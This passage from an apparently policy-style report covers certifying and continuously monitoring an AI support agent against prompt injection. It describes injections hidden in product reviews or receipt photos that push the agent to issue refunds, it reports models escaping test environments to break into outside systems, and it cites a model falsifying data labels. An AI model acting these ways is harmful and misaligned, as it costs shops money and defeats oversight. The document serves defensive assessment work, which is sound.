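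### Kinds of change

The support agent has two kinds of claim, one about how often attacks succeed and one about limits that ordinary code enforces. A change can affect either, both or neither:

| Change | Attack success rate | Refund limits in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Affected, in ways nobody can predict from the new weights | Unaffected |
| Instructions | Affected | Unaffected |
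| Retrieval data | Affected mainly if strangers can write to the source | Unaffected |
| Tools and permissions | Affected, and each success may do more damage | Affected |
| Safety filters | Affected | Unaffected |
| Hosting | Seldom affected, though a compressed copy of the model may reply differently | Affected if the change opens another route to the refund tool |
| Supplier updates | Affected, and the vendor may not hear about the update | Unaffected |
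| Users and attackers | Affected, although the product is the same | Unaffected, unless attackers find a bug |

The limits in the code still hold after most changes, which is a good reason to rely on them wherever possible. The success rate, however, can change with almost any release. In ordinary software, an edited line matters only when the program runs it, but a language model uses its whole system prompt to compute each word of a reply. Editing a sentence about politeness can therefore also affect how the agent answers a demand for a refund.

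The 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra mentioned earlier give a measured example. Astra's original rate of falsifying data labels would have produced about 34 cases in the 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm. The testers found none, which is very unlikely to be chance. The explanation made the model safer, but deleting a similar one could make a model less safe. Adding the explanation may also have changed other behaviours that nobody was measuring.

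### Minor and major changes under Common Criteria

Common Criteria, which certifies products such as firewalls and smart cards, is a poor fit for certifying the support agent, but its procedure for handling changes is useful. Under the scheme's international rules, CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the developer writes an impact analysis report on each change. The certification authority reads the report and decides whether the change is minor or major.

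After a minor change, the authority adds the new version to the existing certificate's listing, usually without outside testing. After a major change, a laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing earlier results that still apply, and the authority issues a new certificate. Sweden's certification body, CSEC, follows a 2024 edition of the rules, and its *Assurance Continuity* (2025) keeps the same two routes.

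The size of a change doesn't determine whether it voids a certificate. CCDB points out that a change to a very small part of a product can have far-reaching effects on assurance, while a widespread change may have none. A bug fix can be minor or major. Several minor changes can add up to a major one, so in Japan IPA tells developers to compare each new version with both the originally certified version and the previous one.

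Whether a model update is major or minor depends on what the certificate covers. If it covers the model's resistance to prompt injection, the developer has to show that the new weights haven't weakened that resistance. Nobody can show this by analysis alone, so the change would be major. If the certificate covers only the refund tool's code, a new model would probably count as a minor change as long as it called the tool in the same way. A shop could then find the latest release on the list of certified products even though no laboratory had tested the new model.

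A separate procedure, called re-assessment, deals with new attacks. The laboratory updates its vulnerability analysis of an unchanged product. The main weakness is that the certificate holder decides whether to request a re-assessment. If the result is bad and the holder keeps the report private, the authority moves the certificate to an archive. If the holder publishes the report, the certificate stays valid, but buyers can see the lower level of resistance.

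### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The Act exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined those changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

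According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the rules for most high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027, and the rules for those in regulated products will apply only from 2 August 2028.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds analysis of applicants' videos. Together these changes are probably substantial. Routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications is harder to classify, and so is a lower cut-off for the shortlist. The lower cut-off changes no code or training data, but it can still change the system's risks.

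In another variant, the system's vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, which significantly changes prediction accuracy. Whether this change counts as substantial depends partly on which changes the initial assessment anticipated. Schnurr notes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. A provider that lists many possible changes at the start may avoid later assessments, so an independent party should check that the list is specific.

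However, the Act often doesn't require an independent assessor. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers of high-risk systems for employment, education and several other uses assess themselves. Even after a substantial model update, the new assessment may be another self-assessment. Systems below the high-risk level need no conformity assessment, so the Act would not require one when the support agent's model changes.

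A planned change to one component can also make another less reliable. In Schnurr's hospital example, one AI system estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert staff on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, so the change is probably not substantial. The ward alerts may still become less reliable, although nobody has changed the second system. The support agent's input filter could have the same problem if the vendor tuned it to the weaknesses of one model and the supplier then changed the model.

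### Change plans for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review changes to medical software before the maker makes them. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024, reissued August 2025) describes what the maker's plan for these changes should contain. The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make. It explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against pass marks fixed in advance, and release the update. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

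Once FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release the listed changes without another application, provided it follows the plan. If a change misses its pass mark and the maker can't resolve the failure, it should record the failure and not release the change. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and so will most changes to the plan itself.

FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The maker should compare each new version with both the original and the last modified version. It should also tell users how updates may affect the product's performance.

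This approach works well for retraining on new data of the same type, but not for switching to a supplier's new general-purpose model. The plan should describe the training data and method, and a company that rents the model usually knows little about either. FDA would probably want a new application for the switch.

The three rules can therefore lead to different decisions about similar updates:

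| Rule | Who decides | The maker retrains its own model as planned | A supplier releases a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | The certification authority, using the developer's report | Major if the certificate covers the model's behaviour | Major if the certificate covers the model's behaviour; probably minor if the model is outside the boundary |
| EU AI Act | Usually the provider at first | Exempt if the system keeps learning and the provider documented the change in advance | Substantial if unplanned and it affects compliance or the intended purpose |
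| FDA plan | FDA, before the change | Allowed if it follows the plan and passes the tests | Probably needs a new application |

The FDA's approach is the best model for the support agent's frequent releases, because the vendor knows in advance which tests it must pass. As in Common Criteria, an independent body should decide whether a change voids the certificate, because the vendor has a commercial reason to call its own changes harmless.

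### A procedure for the support agent

The vendor and the assessor could handle each change in five steps:

1. The vendor classifies the change, using the kinds listed above. If a release contains several changes, it lists them all.
2. The vendor identifies the claims that depend on the changed part. If it can't explain why a claim is unaffected, it treats the claim as affected.
3. The assessor reruns the tests for the affected claims, using some attacks the vendor hasn't seen.
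4. The assessor compares the results with those for the originally certified version as well as the previous release.
5. The assessor keeps the certificate if the evidence still supports every claim. It limits the certificate if the problem affects only a function or use that the vendor can block. Otherwise, it withdraws the certificate.

The assessor should also check a random selection of the changes that the vendor classified as harmless.

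An assessor who compares each release only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. Suppose attacks succeed against the certified version 0.03% of the time, and each release adds 0.01 percentage points. In 10,000 attempts, the assessor would expect three successes against the certified version and four against the next release, a difference that could easily be chance. After seven such releases, the rate would reach the 0.1% limit. Comparing the seventh release with the certified version would make the decline easier to detect, because the assessor would expect ten successes rather than three.

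The assessor can reduce the testing needed for each wording edit by turning the input filter off, because attacks then succeed more often and a change is easier to measure. In the earlier example, the success rate was 0.1% with the filter on and 2% with it off. To rule out a doubling of the rate with 95% confidence, and have an 80% chance of passing an unchanged agent, the assessor needs roughly 12,000 attempts on each version with the filter on, but only about 600 with it off. The shorter test works only if the filter hasn't changed and the certified version was far enough below the limit that a somewhat higher rate would still be acceptable.

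### Five changes to the support agent

The vendor first edits the system prompt to make the agent sound friendlier. The refund code stays the same, so only the attack success rate needs retesting. With the filter off, 12 of 600 attacks succeed against the certified version and 13 of 600 against the new one. The two results are close enough to rule out a doubling of the success rate, so the assessor keeps the certificate valid. If 25 had succeeded against the new version, the vendor should have held back the edit until the agent passed a full test.

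Next, a shop wants the agent to search product reviews. Anyone can write a review, so a stranger could hide instructions in one and wait for an honest customer to ask about the product. The original test covered help pages, which only shop staff can write, but it didn't include this route. Until the assessor has tested attacks planted in reviews, the certificate should exclude the feature, and the vendor should block refunds and emails in any conversation that uses a review.

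Then the vendor raises the refund limit from $200 to $500. Even if this changes only one number, it makes one of the certified claims false. Five successful attacks a month could now cost $2,500 instead of $1,000, and larger refunds may attract more attackers. The assessor can quickly check that the tool rejects a request for $501, but that doesn't make the old certificate apply. The assessor should limit the existing certificate to shops that keep the $200 setting and issue a new one for $500 only after reviewing the larger possible losses. If the vendor also changes the amount in the system prompt, the assessor has to repeat the attack test.

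The supplier's model update needs a full test, even if the supplier reports that the new model is more secure. The assessor could use the largest of the tests described earlier, which allows up to five successes in about 10,510 attempts. The vendor should keep customers on the old model until the new one passes. If the supplier plans to retire the old model, the vendor has to book the test before that date. The certificate doesn't cover the new model until the assessor has finished. Any claims about poisoning or trojans also need new evidence from the supplier.

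Finally, researchers publish a new way to hide instructions in photographs of receipts. The agent hasn't changed, and the claim about the original attack set may still be true, but a shop cares about attacks that work now. The assessor should be able to add new attacks without the vendor's permission. If 300 attempts produce no successes, the upper confidence bound on this attack's success rate is about 1%. That is too high to support the vendor's 0.1% limit for this attack alone, but it shows that the attack doesn't usually work. If 30 of them succeed, the assessor should limit the certificate to a configuration that rejects photographs, or withdraw the certificate if the vendor refuses to block photographs.

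### Detecting changes that nobody announces

The procedure works only if the vendor and the assessor know that something has changed. For the rented model, the first safeguard is version pinning, which means requesting a fixed, dated version instead of the latest one. The vendor should also log the version identifier returned with each reply. Pinning prevents accidental upgrades, but the vendor still has to trust the supplier's label, and the supplier might change its filters or hardware without changing the model's name.

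The daily comparison of answers to 200 fixed questions gives some independent evidence of changes to the system. The assessor first runs the questions many times on the certified version to learn how much its answers normally vary. Suppose that, on average, 10 of the 200 answers (5%) differ from the usual ones even when nobody has changed anything. The assessor must then choose how many differences should raise an alarm.

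If 16 or more differences raise an alarm, an unchanged model will cause a false alarm on about 4.4% of days, or 16 times a year. Raising the threshold to 20 reduces this to about one false alarm a year. But at that threshold, the assessor would have only a slightly better than even chance on any given day of noticing an update that doubled the average number of differences to 20.

A better method is for the assessor to keep the threshold at 16, rerun all 200 questions after an alarm, and investigate only if the second run also has at least 16 differences. If the runs are independent, this produces fewer than one false alarm a year and still detects the doubled rate on about 73% of days.

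Even a real difference may not be a security problem. The supplier might have moved the model to other processors, or someone might have changed how it formats dates. The assessor should first ask the vendor and the supplier what happened, then run a short attack test. If neither the vendor nor the supplier can explain the difference, the assessor should treat it as a supplier update and run the full test.

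The assessor is more likely to notice a slight retraining if its questions include attacks that the certified model only narrowly resists, because a small change is more likely to affect those results. It should also send the questions at irregular times through ordinary accounts, and regularly replace some of the questions, so the supplier can't easily recognise them.

### Slow fixes and outdated certificates

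Strict rules can leave customers exposed while the assessor tests a fix. In the worst case described earlier, where every attacker uses a wording that works half the time, a two-week wait for the assessor could cost the shops about $233,000.

*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict in military equipment. Armed forces buy hardware to last for decades, while software patches arrive every few weeks or months and AI model updates can take hours. The paper calls for incremental certification, but its plan is to demonstrate it only between 2027 and 2029.

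Common Criteria has an extension for patches. According to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, assessors examine the original product and the manufacturer's processes, but the extension doesn't require them to test the final patched product. This lets the manufacturer release fixes quickly. For a language model, though, approval of the process is weaker evidence, because the effects of a change are hard to predict.

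The support agent's vendor should be able to release some fixes immediately and have them tested afterwards. Changes such as switching off a tool, lowering a refund limit or adding a rule that blocks more messages will rarely help an attacker. Replacing the whole filter is riskier, because the new one might stop the latest attack but miss older ones. The vendor can switch off automatic refunds while the assessor tests the replacement. Customers will have to wait for a person to approve their refunds, but the shops won't have to rely on a filter that has a known weakness or hasn't been tested.

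Lax rules cause harm that is harder to see. A vendor could describe every release as a minor improvement, and after a year the certified agent and the current one might have different models, prompts and filters. Common Criteria generally limits maintenance to two years after certification, which is far too long for an agent with 26 releases a year.

The best compromise is a short plan, approved by the assessor in advance, that is strict about changes that give the agent more power or replace its model. Friendlier wording and new help pages written by shop staff can go through the shorter test. New tools, higher limits and sources open to strangers need the assessor's approval before release. The plan can include a supplier's new model if the agent must pass the full test first, because the attack success rate depends on what the agent does, not on how the supplier trained the model. Even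 if every change passes the shorter test, the assessor should run a full test each quarter, since several small changes may together have made the agent less secure.

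## Monitoring between assessments and suspending a certificate

The support agent gets a full attack test every quarter, but it can become less secure the day after one test and stay that way until the next. The vendor reports its deliberate changes, but it may not notice that an engineer left the input filter off after a repair, or that attackers are sharing a new wording for an attack. Someone has to look for such problems between assessments, and the vendor and the shops need to know in advance what happens to the certificate when a check fails.

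### How long a harmful change goes unnoticed

If a harmful change is equally likely on any day, the average wait until the next test is half the interval between tests. Yearly testing therefore finds the change after about 183 days on average, and quarterly testing, which AIUC-1 requires, finds it after about 46. The support agent handles about 33,000 conversations a day, or some 1.5 million in 46 days.

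Suppose the change is that someone switched off the input filter, which raises the attack success rate from 0.1% to 2%. With 5,000 attacks a month, 100 would succeed, at a cost of up to $20,000 a month:

| Interval between checks | Average delay | Conversations by then | Possible loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 183 days | 6 million | $120,000 |
| A quarter | 46 days | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
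| A release (14 days) | 7 days | 230,000 | $4,600 |
| A day | 12 hours | 16,000 | $330 |
| Five minutes | 2.5 minutes | 57 | $1 |

These figures assume that the first check after the change detects it. If each check has an independent probability d of detecting the change, and T is the interval between checks, the average delay is

T/2 + T(1 − d)/d

A quarterly test that detects a subtle weakness only half the time would take 137 days on average to find it. Running the test twice as often would cut this to 68 days, while a quarterly test that always detected the weakness would cut it to 46. A test that includes no attack of the relevant kind won't find the weakness however often it runs.

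### A rhythm for each kind of evidence

The vendor can't run 10,510 test attacks every five minutes, and it doesn't need to. A script can check within seconds whether the filter is on. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposal published in November for deciding whether an AI system may operate, separates four activities that need different rhythms. They could apply to the support agent like this:

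| Activity | What it establishes | For the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Whether a value has crossed a limit set in advance | Every five minutes, compare the model identifier, prompt, filter settings and refund code with the approved versions; every day, check the refund records and the 200 fixed questions |
| Scheduled challenge | Whether controls and monitors still work under realistic failure | A short attack test for each release that could affect the model's behaviour, and a full test every quarter |
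| Event-triggered reassessment | Whether particular evidence still holds after an event | After a change, an incident, a failed check or a newly published attack |
| Calendar-based review | Whether the evidence and the permission to operate are still current | Every year, managers and the assessor review the scope, the thresholds and the risks the vendor has accepted |

Scripts like those in ETSI's method can do the monitoring, but monitoring doesn't show that the controls work. For example, a filter could be on all year and stop none of the latest attacks.

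For its highest-priority risks, R-BED suggests a daily check of signals, a weekly review by a person, a monthly retest of controls and permission to operate for at most 90 days. For its lowest-priority risks, it suggests monthly signal checks and a yearly interval for everything else. Srivastava calls these intervals illustrative. They don't come from data, and nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions. The vendor should instead choose each interval by asking how quickly something could go wrong and how much harm the average delay would cause.

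The more useful part of the proposal is the Evidence Validity Register, which records how long each piece of evidence remains valid. The entry for the support agent's attack success rate would list the test, its date, its owner and its uncertainty. It would also include the exact model, prompt, filter and tools the assessor tested, a review date and the events that require a new test.

The register also records how strongly the evidence depends on each component. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, a minor one requires a retest, and a patch requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds. Changes to less important components have milder effects. If an entry lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest, so the vendor gains nothing by leaving the list empty.

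The method works only if these dependencies are listed accurately. In Srivastava's fictitious example, a refund agent's server rejects refunds above a limit, whatever the model requests. The example lists the model as a critical dependency, so a major model update still invalidates the evidence that the server enforces the limit. For the support agent, it would make more sense to list the refund tool's code as critical and the model as peripheral. The register also doesn't add up small changes, so the vendor needs the quarterly test to catch a gradual decline.

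### FedRAMP and its 20x programme

US government IT has two precedents for keeping an approval current. FedRAMP certifies cloud services for federal agencies, and each agency then decides whether to authorise its own use of a service. Most certified services have followed an older route, Rev5, which uses monthly vulnerability scans. In a June notice, FedRAMP (2026) called those scans insufficient and made new rules mandatory from 7 December 2026. Services that aren't ready by then can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

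A newer route, 20x, relies more on automated evidence. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was no longer a pilot. Both routes use classes in place of the old impact levels. For example, Class C was formerly "Moderate", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires a Class C provider to check its machines and their settings at least every three days on the 20x route, or every month under Rev5. On either route, it must check everything that isn't machine-based every three months. The provider should reduce the danger from the most serious flaws within two days of evaluating them if attackers can probably exploit them over the internet. Failures in the detection process also count as vulnerabilities.

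The certification rules add requirements for "Key Security Indicators", which cover capabilities such as logging changes and restricting network traffic. FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated checks for each indicator in Class C, and six months of past results once the service has operated that long.

Despite automation, an outside assessor must still examine the service every year. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires the assessor to inspect the security measures themselves, including code where appropriate, and not only documents or screenshots. The assessor must also confirm that the measures have the intended effect. Between assessments, FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires agencies to review each report a provider issues about its certified service.

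Most of the known results are counts of submissions and certifications. Bright Defense's *FedRAMP 20x Accelerates Continuous Validation* reports that the second phase of the pilot drew 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certification under 20x on 2 November 2026. These results show that companies can produce the evidence, but they don't measure whether the frequent checks prevent breaches.

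FedRAMP treats AI services much like other cloud services. In August 2025, it began prioritizing conversational AI products that federal workers would use routinely (FedRAMP, 2025). The criteria covered login features, role-based access, separation of customers' data and demand from agencies, but not how the model behaves under attack.

In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, and said agencies could use models up to GPT-5.5. The date suggests this was a pilot authorization. Nextgov's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reported that staff at the US health department had access to the newer GPT-5.6 models by late July. An agency can therefore have current evidence about the service's accounts and networks while the model it relies on changes.

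### Continuous authorization in the US defence department

The US defence department normally requires an "authorization to operate" before anyone can use a system. Getting the first one can take 6 to 36 months, and the process can add more than $1.5 million to a system's operating costs, according to ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook* (2025). Developers may have written several newer versions of the software by the time officials approve it.

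In a memo, the Department of Defense (2022) also allowed approved teams to get a continuous authorization, which leaves the original authorization in place but changes the requirements for renewing it. The continuous authorization has no expiry date and stays in force as long as the team maintains the required level of security in real time. Besides monitoring, the team needs active defence against attackers and an approved way of building and releasing software. Federal News Network reported that the department can revoke the continuous authorization at any time, for example if monitoring shows poor security.

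The Department of Defense's *cATO Evaluation Criteria* sets out three things to assess continually: the organisation's processes, its teams' skills and its use of an authorised software platform. The organisation can then release new components that stay within agreed risk limits without a new authorisation for each one. Officials approve a way of working instead of examining each version before release, which is a bigger change than running the old checks more often.

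The arrangement suits ordinary software, where good release procedures catch many faults. For an AI service, it works only if the agreed limits cover the model's behaviour. Otherwise, a team could replace the support agent's model, follow every procedure and still release an agent that is easier to hijack.

Evidence on results is mostly anecdotal. *History*, by Rise8, a consultancy that works on such authorizations, says that many organisations got the benefits of continuous release "without doing the work", and describes the 2022 memo as an attempt to fix this. Rise8 has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the claim is plausible, since an approval with no expiry date is valuable even to a team that monitors badly.

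MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reports that in September 2025 the Department of Defense introduced a five-phase model focused on automation and continuous monitoring to replace its previous framework.

### Alarms that nobody has time to read

The support agent's vendor also has to watch live conversations for attacks. Earlier examples assumed 5,000 attacks a month, but suppose attackers lose interest and only 100 arrive among the 1,000,000 conversations. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary conversations would raise about 1,095 alerts:

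- 95 real attacks (95% of 100)
- about 1,000 false alarms (0.1% of 999,900)

Only 9% of the alerts are real. With 5,000 attacks, the same detector would raise 5,745 alerts, and 83% would be real. The vendor therefore can't judge how useful the alerts will be without knowing how common attacks are.

Reviewing 1,095 alerts a month at five minutes each takes about 91 hours. An employee who finds that ten out of eleven are false alarms may soon start closing them unread. R-BED sensibly treats this as a monitoring failure that someone must report to a manager with the power to act.

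The vendor can reduce the load by sending an immediate alert only when a flagged conversation also led to a refund or an email. If 5% of ordinary conversations lead to one of these, and wrongly flagged conversations do so at the same rate, immediate false alarms fall from 1,000 to 50. Staff can review the other flagged conversations in a weekly batch. This rule would delay alerts about private data that the agent discloses in its reply, so the vendor needs a separate check that compares personal details in replies with the logged-in customer's record.

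A language model could also sort the alerts, but an attack that fooled the support agent might fool the model reviewing it. DNV's *CertifAI* describes an EU research project on continuous certification that ran until August 2026 and included trials on rail systems and smart grids. DNV, which certifies products itself, writes that having AI monitor and assure other AI "requires further research". Until there is better evidence, people should review a random sample of the alerts the model dismisses.

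### Keeping the evidence honest

The vendor produces most of this evidence and has a commercial reason to omit or delete unfavorable records. Signed logs make it harder to alter records later. Each entry contains a cryptographic hash of the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. Every hour, the vendor signs the latest hash and sends it to the assessor, who can then tell whether anyone has rewritten earlier entries. But a signature doesn't show that an entry was true when the vendor wrote it, or that the vendor recorded every event.

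The assessor can fill part of this gap by collecting evidence directly, for example through its own read-only account at the payment company. It should read settings from the system that deploys them, not from a copy the vendor prepared. FedRAMP recommends something similar for firewall rules. It also requires assessors to check that the provider has published the assessors' findings without changing their meaning.

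Unannounced checks test the whole chain of evidence. Each month, the assessor could hold 50 conversations through ordinary-looking accounts and then look for them in the logs. If the vendor's system loses 5% of conversations at random, the assessor has a 92% chance of finding at least one missing. If it loses only 1%, the chance is 39%, so the assessor may take several months to notice the loss. The planted conversations should include attacks, to measure how many the detector misses, and refund requests that an employee should refuse.

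Planted attacks also contain no real customer's data. To protect customers' privacy, the assessor should receive as few real conversations as possible. The vendor can run the assessor's scripts on its own servers and send back only the counts. When the assessor needs to read a flagged conversation, the vendor can replace names and order numbers with codes, using the same code for the same customer so that repeated attacks stay visible. The messages may still contain private details that the codes don't hide, such as a customer's illness or street.

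The assessor should therefore read such conversations on the vendor's systems, using an account whose access is logged each time, and the contract should set a deletion date for any copies. The monitoring must also not create a new weakness. FedRAMP advises providers not to weaken a system's security to make scanning easier. For the support agent, this means the assessor's account should not be able to issue refunds or change settings, because somebody might steal its password.

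### From a failed check to withdrawal

FedRAMP requires every certified service to keep an inbox where FedRAMP can reach it in an emergency, and tests these inboxes each quarter. FedRAMP (2026) reported that 652 services responded to the July 2026 test and ten did not. It had emailed the ten on 7 July, sent four follow-ups and asked their government customers for help. It named them publicly on 22 July. They had until 4 August to submit a corrective action plan, or they would lose their certification the next day.

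FedRAMP also told agencies about services that had replied late, but didn't name those services publicly as long as they submitted a plan on time. Its public marketplace now has an "In Remediation" status and shows each product's certification history, so buyers can see past problems as well as the current status.

The 29 days from the first email to possible revocation are reasonable for an unanswered inbox. For the support agent, they would be much too long. In the worst case described earlier, the shops could lose nearly $500,000 in that period. The vendor and the certification body could agree on a faster procedure:

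| Step | Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Failed check | Within an hour | The vendor switches off automatic refunds or any other affected function, and the assessor begins to confirm the failure |
| Repair | Within 14 days | The vendor fixes the fault, and the assessor retests with attacks the vendor hasn't seen |
| Public notice | Within two days of confirmation | The certificate's web page names the affected function and versions; shops also get a direct warning |
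| Suspension | At once if the vendor won't block the function, otherwise after 14 days without a successful repair | The certificate stops covering that function, or the whole agent if the vendor can't isolate the fault |
| Withdrawal | After 90 days of suspension, or at once if the vendor falsified evidence | The certificate ends, and the vendor has to apply again |

Shops should get the warning immediately, but the details of a public notice should wait until the vendor has blocked the attack, because those details could help other attackers.

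How much confirmation a failure needs depends on the claim. One refund above $200 disproves the claim that the refund tool rejects such requests, so the assessor only has to confirm that the record is genuine. A failed attack test needs more confirmation because it may be due to bad luck. An agent with a true attack success rate of 0.03% has about a 10% chance of failing the largest of the tests described earlier, and a 34% chance of failing at least once in four quarterly tests. Automatic suspension would therefore cause about a third of vendors with such agents to lose their certificates, at least temporarily, each year.

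The assessor can allow a second test of the same size after a failure and suspend the certificate only if the agent fails both. This lowers the chance of a wrongful suspension to about 4% a year, but it gives an agent exactly at the limit a 9.75% chance of passing each quarter instead of 5%. The assessor can correct for this by making both tests stricter. Refunds that need a person's approval can continue during the second test, so the shops don't have to be left exposed.

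### The incidents of summer 2026

In summer 2026, AI developers disclosed incidents in which models reached outside systems during testing, including the break-ins mentioned earlier at another company and a real website.

The procedure above would have worked only partly. Checks on the deployed support agent would have found nothing, because the models were running in a developer's test environment. A certificate for the developer's organisation would be relevant only if it covered that environment. If it did, a script could try to reach the internet from inside the environment every five minutes and stop all tests if it connected. That would probably catch a careless setup, but the check might still pass if a model escaped through an unknown flaw. The developer also has to monitor outgoing traffic, using a separate system that the model can't alter.

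The incidents also show that warning customers isn't enough, because the owner of the attacked website may not be one. The developer should first stop the tests and warn the victim, then tell its assessor and its customers. When a serious kind of harm has occurred, R-BED's default is to stop the system pending review. That is right for the test programme, but shutting down every product that uses the developer's models would be excessive unless the investigation found a weakness they shared.

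Such an incident at the support agent's supplier should trigger a reassessment of the agent. The measured attack success rate would still hold if the model and safeguards had not changed. But the assessor would need to know whether anyone, including the escaped model, had been able to copy or alter the weights, or had obtained passwords for the service the vendor rents. Until the supplier answered, the certificate should list its claims about weight theft and tampering as unresolved. If the supplier refused to answer, the certification body should suspend those claims, even if the agent still passed every attack test.

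## Choosing an assessor and keeping the assessor independent

An assessor that suspends the support agent's certificate harms the vendor, which pays the assessor's fees. The vendor wants a certificate quickly and cheaply. The shops want to hear about every weakness, but they usually have no say in which assessor the vendor hires. Even an honest assessor may start giving the vendor the benefit of the doubt on borderline results, so the contract has to protect the assessor from this pressure before there is a bad result.

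### What independence means in practice

Any outside firm can call itself independent. A shop can learn more by asking five questions:

- **Who selected the assessor?** A vendor with a free choice can ask three firms how strict they would be and hire the most lenient.
- **Who pays?** The vendor nearly always does. This is tolerable if the fee is fixed in advance and the assessor receives it whatever the result.
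- **Who sets the scope?** An assessor who agrees to leave out the refund tool can do careful work and still produce a misleading certificate.
- **Who may publish?** If the vendor can veto publication, shops will see only the good results.
- **What else does the assessor sell to the vendor?** A firm that designed the input filter would be grading its own work when it attacked the agent. A firm that earns $400,000 a year from the vendor in consulting fees may not want to risk them over a $50,000 test.

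Strict assessors can also lose business to lax ones. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to AI products. Buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims, so good products earn no premium. Likewise, if two certificates look alike to a shop, the vendor has little reason to pay for the stricter one. Professional investors find such judgements hard too. In a survey cited in the paper, only 14% of 56 venture-capital practitioners rated their own ability to assess risks as good.

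### What accreditation polices

In older fields, accreditation bodies deal with part of this problem. They examine an assessor's procedures, watch its staff at work and can withdraw its accreditation. The assessor pays the accreditation body, but the pressure to please a paying client is weaker here, especially in European countries, where a single national accreditation body doesn't compete for clients.

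ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, has the most detailed rules on conflicts of interest. A certification body may not sell consultancy on the kind of system it certifies. Someone who has advised a client must wait two years before auditing it, and the person who decides on the certificate can't be one of the auditors. The body also may not suggest that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper if the client used a particular consultant.

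ISO/IEC 17065 bars bodies that certify products and services from designing or supplying what they certify and from advising their clients on it. AIUC helps companies before it tests and certifies their agents, which could count as consultancy under this rule, depending on how specific the help is.

Meeting either standard does not make an assessor good at attacking language models. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, is the closest fit. It requires a laboratory to show that its methods work and to evaluate the uncertainty of its results.

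| Rules | Who follows them | Do they cover attack tests on the support agent? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | No. Auditors must understand AI, but they judge the company's procedures |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products and services | Only if the certification scheme includes such tests |
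| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Yes, if the laboratory's accreditation lists the test method |
| AICPA's standards and ethics code | Licensed accountants | Only if the examined controls include such tests |

Accreditation always has a scope, so a shop should ask to see the list of activities it covers. Even a laboratory accredited to test for prompt injection might use its own method, because the field has not agreed on one. The accreditation would show that the laboratory had validated this method and applied it consistently, but its results might not be comparable with another laboratory's.

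SOC 2 engagements fall under a separate system for accountants. According to Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, US state law reserves these engagements for licensed accountants, who must follow AICPA's attestation standards. They must be independent of the client and may not take on management's responsibilities, such as designing the controls they examine. A state board can enforce these rules by taking away an accountant's licence.

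### Why continuous work makes independence harder

A continuous assessor has closer ties to the vendor than a traditional auditor, who visits, writes a report and leaves. The assessor keeps software connected to the vendor's systems, works with the same engineers every month and depends on a fee that the vendor can stop paying.

The assessor's software can put the assessor in the position of checking its own work. If the script that copies refund records stops for three weeks, the assessor would have to admit its own mistake to report the gap. The assessor could also start running the product. If it notices that the input filter is off and switches it back on, next month it will be assessing a control that it operates. The assessor should report the fault and leave the vendor to repair it.

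The fees are a more obvious problem. An assessor that charges $10,000 a month loses $120,000 a year if a suspension makes the vendor change assessors. The loss matters most to a small firm with few clients. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when one listed audit client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row. A firm that tests AI agents could easily exceed that share with its first large client, so it should at least disclose what share of its fees comes from that client.

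Some companies sell both the monitoring and the audit. YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile, describes a company whose software collects evidence and monitors controls while its own accounting practice performs the audit. The profile presents having an auditor from the first day as an advantage for clients. An early auditor can prevent wasted work, but the audit practice has to judge evidence from its own company's software, and the company could lose a software subscriber if a client fails the audit.

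More often, the software company refers its clients to outside accountants. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, dozens of vendors now sell tools for SOC 2 work, and some promise results in weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors can't sign the reports because they aren't accounting firms, so some have built networks of accounting firms, which are often small. Their marketing sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year.

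A small accounting firm in a software company's referral network may depend more on that company than on any single client. If the firm finds too many problems or takes too long, the referrals may stop. The volume of reports also makes careful work difficult. If five examiners completed 1,000 reports in a year, each examiner would have about one working day per report.

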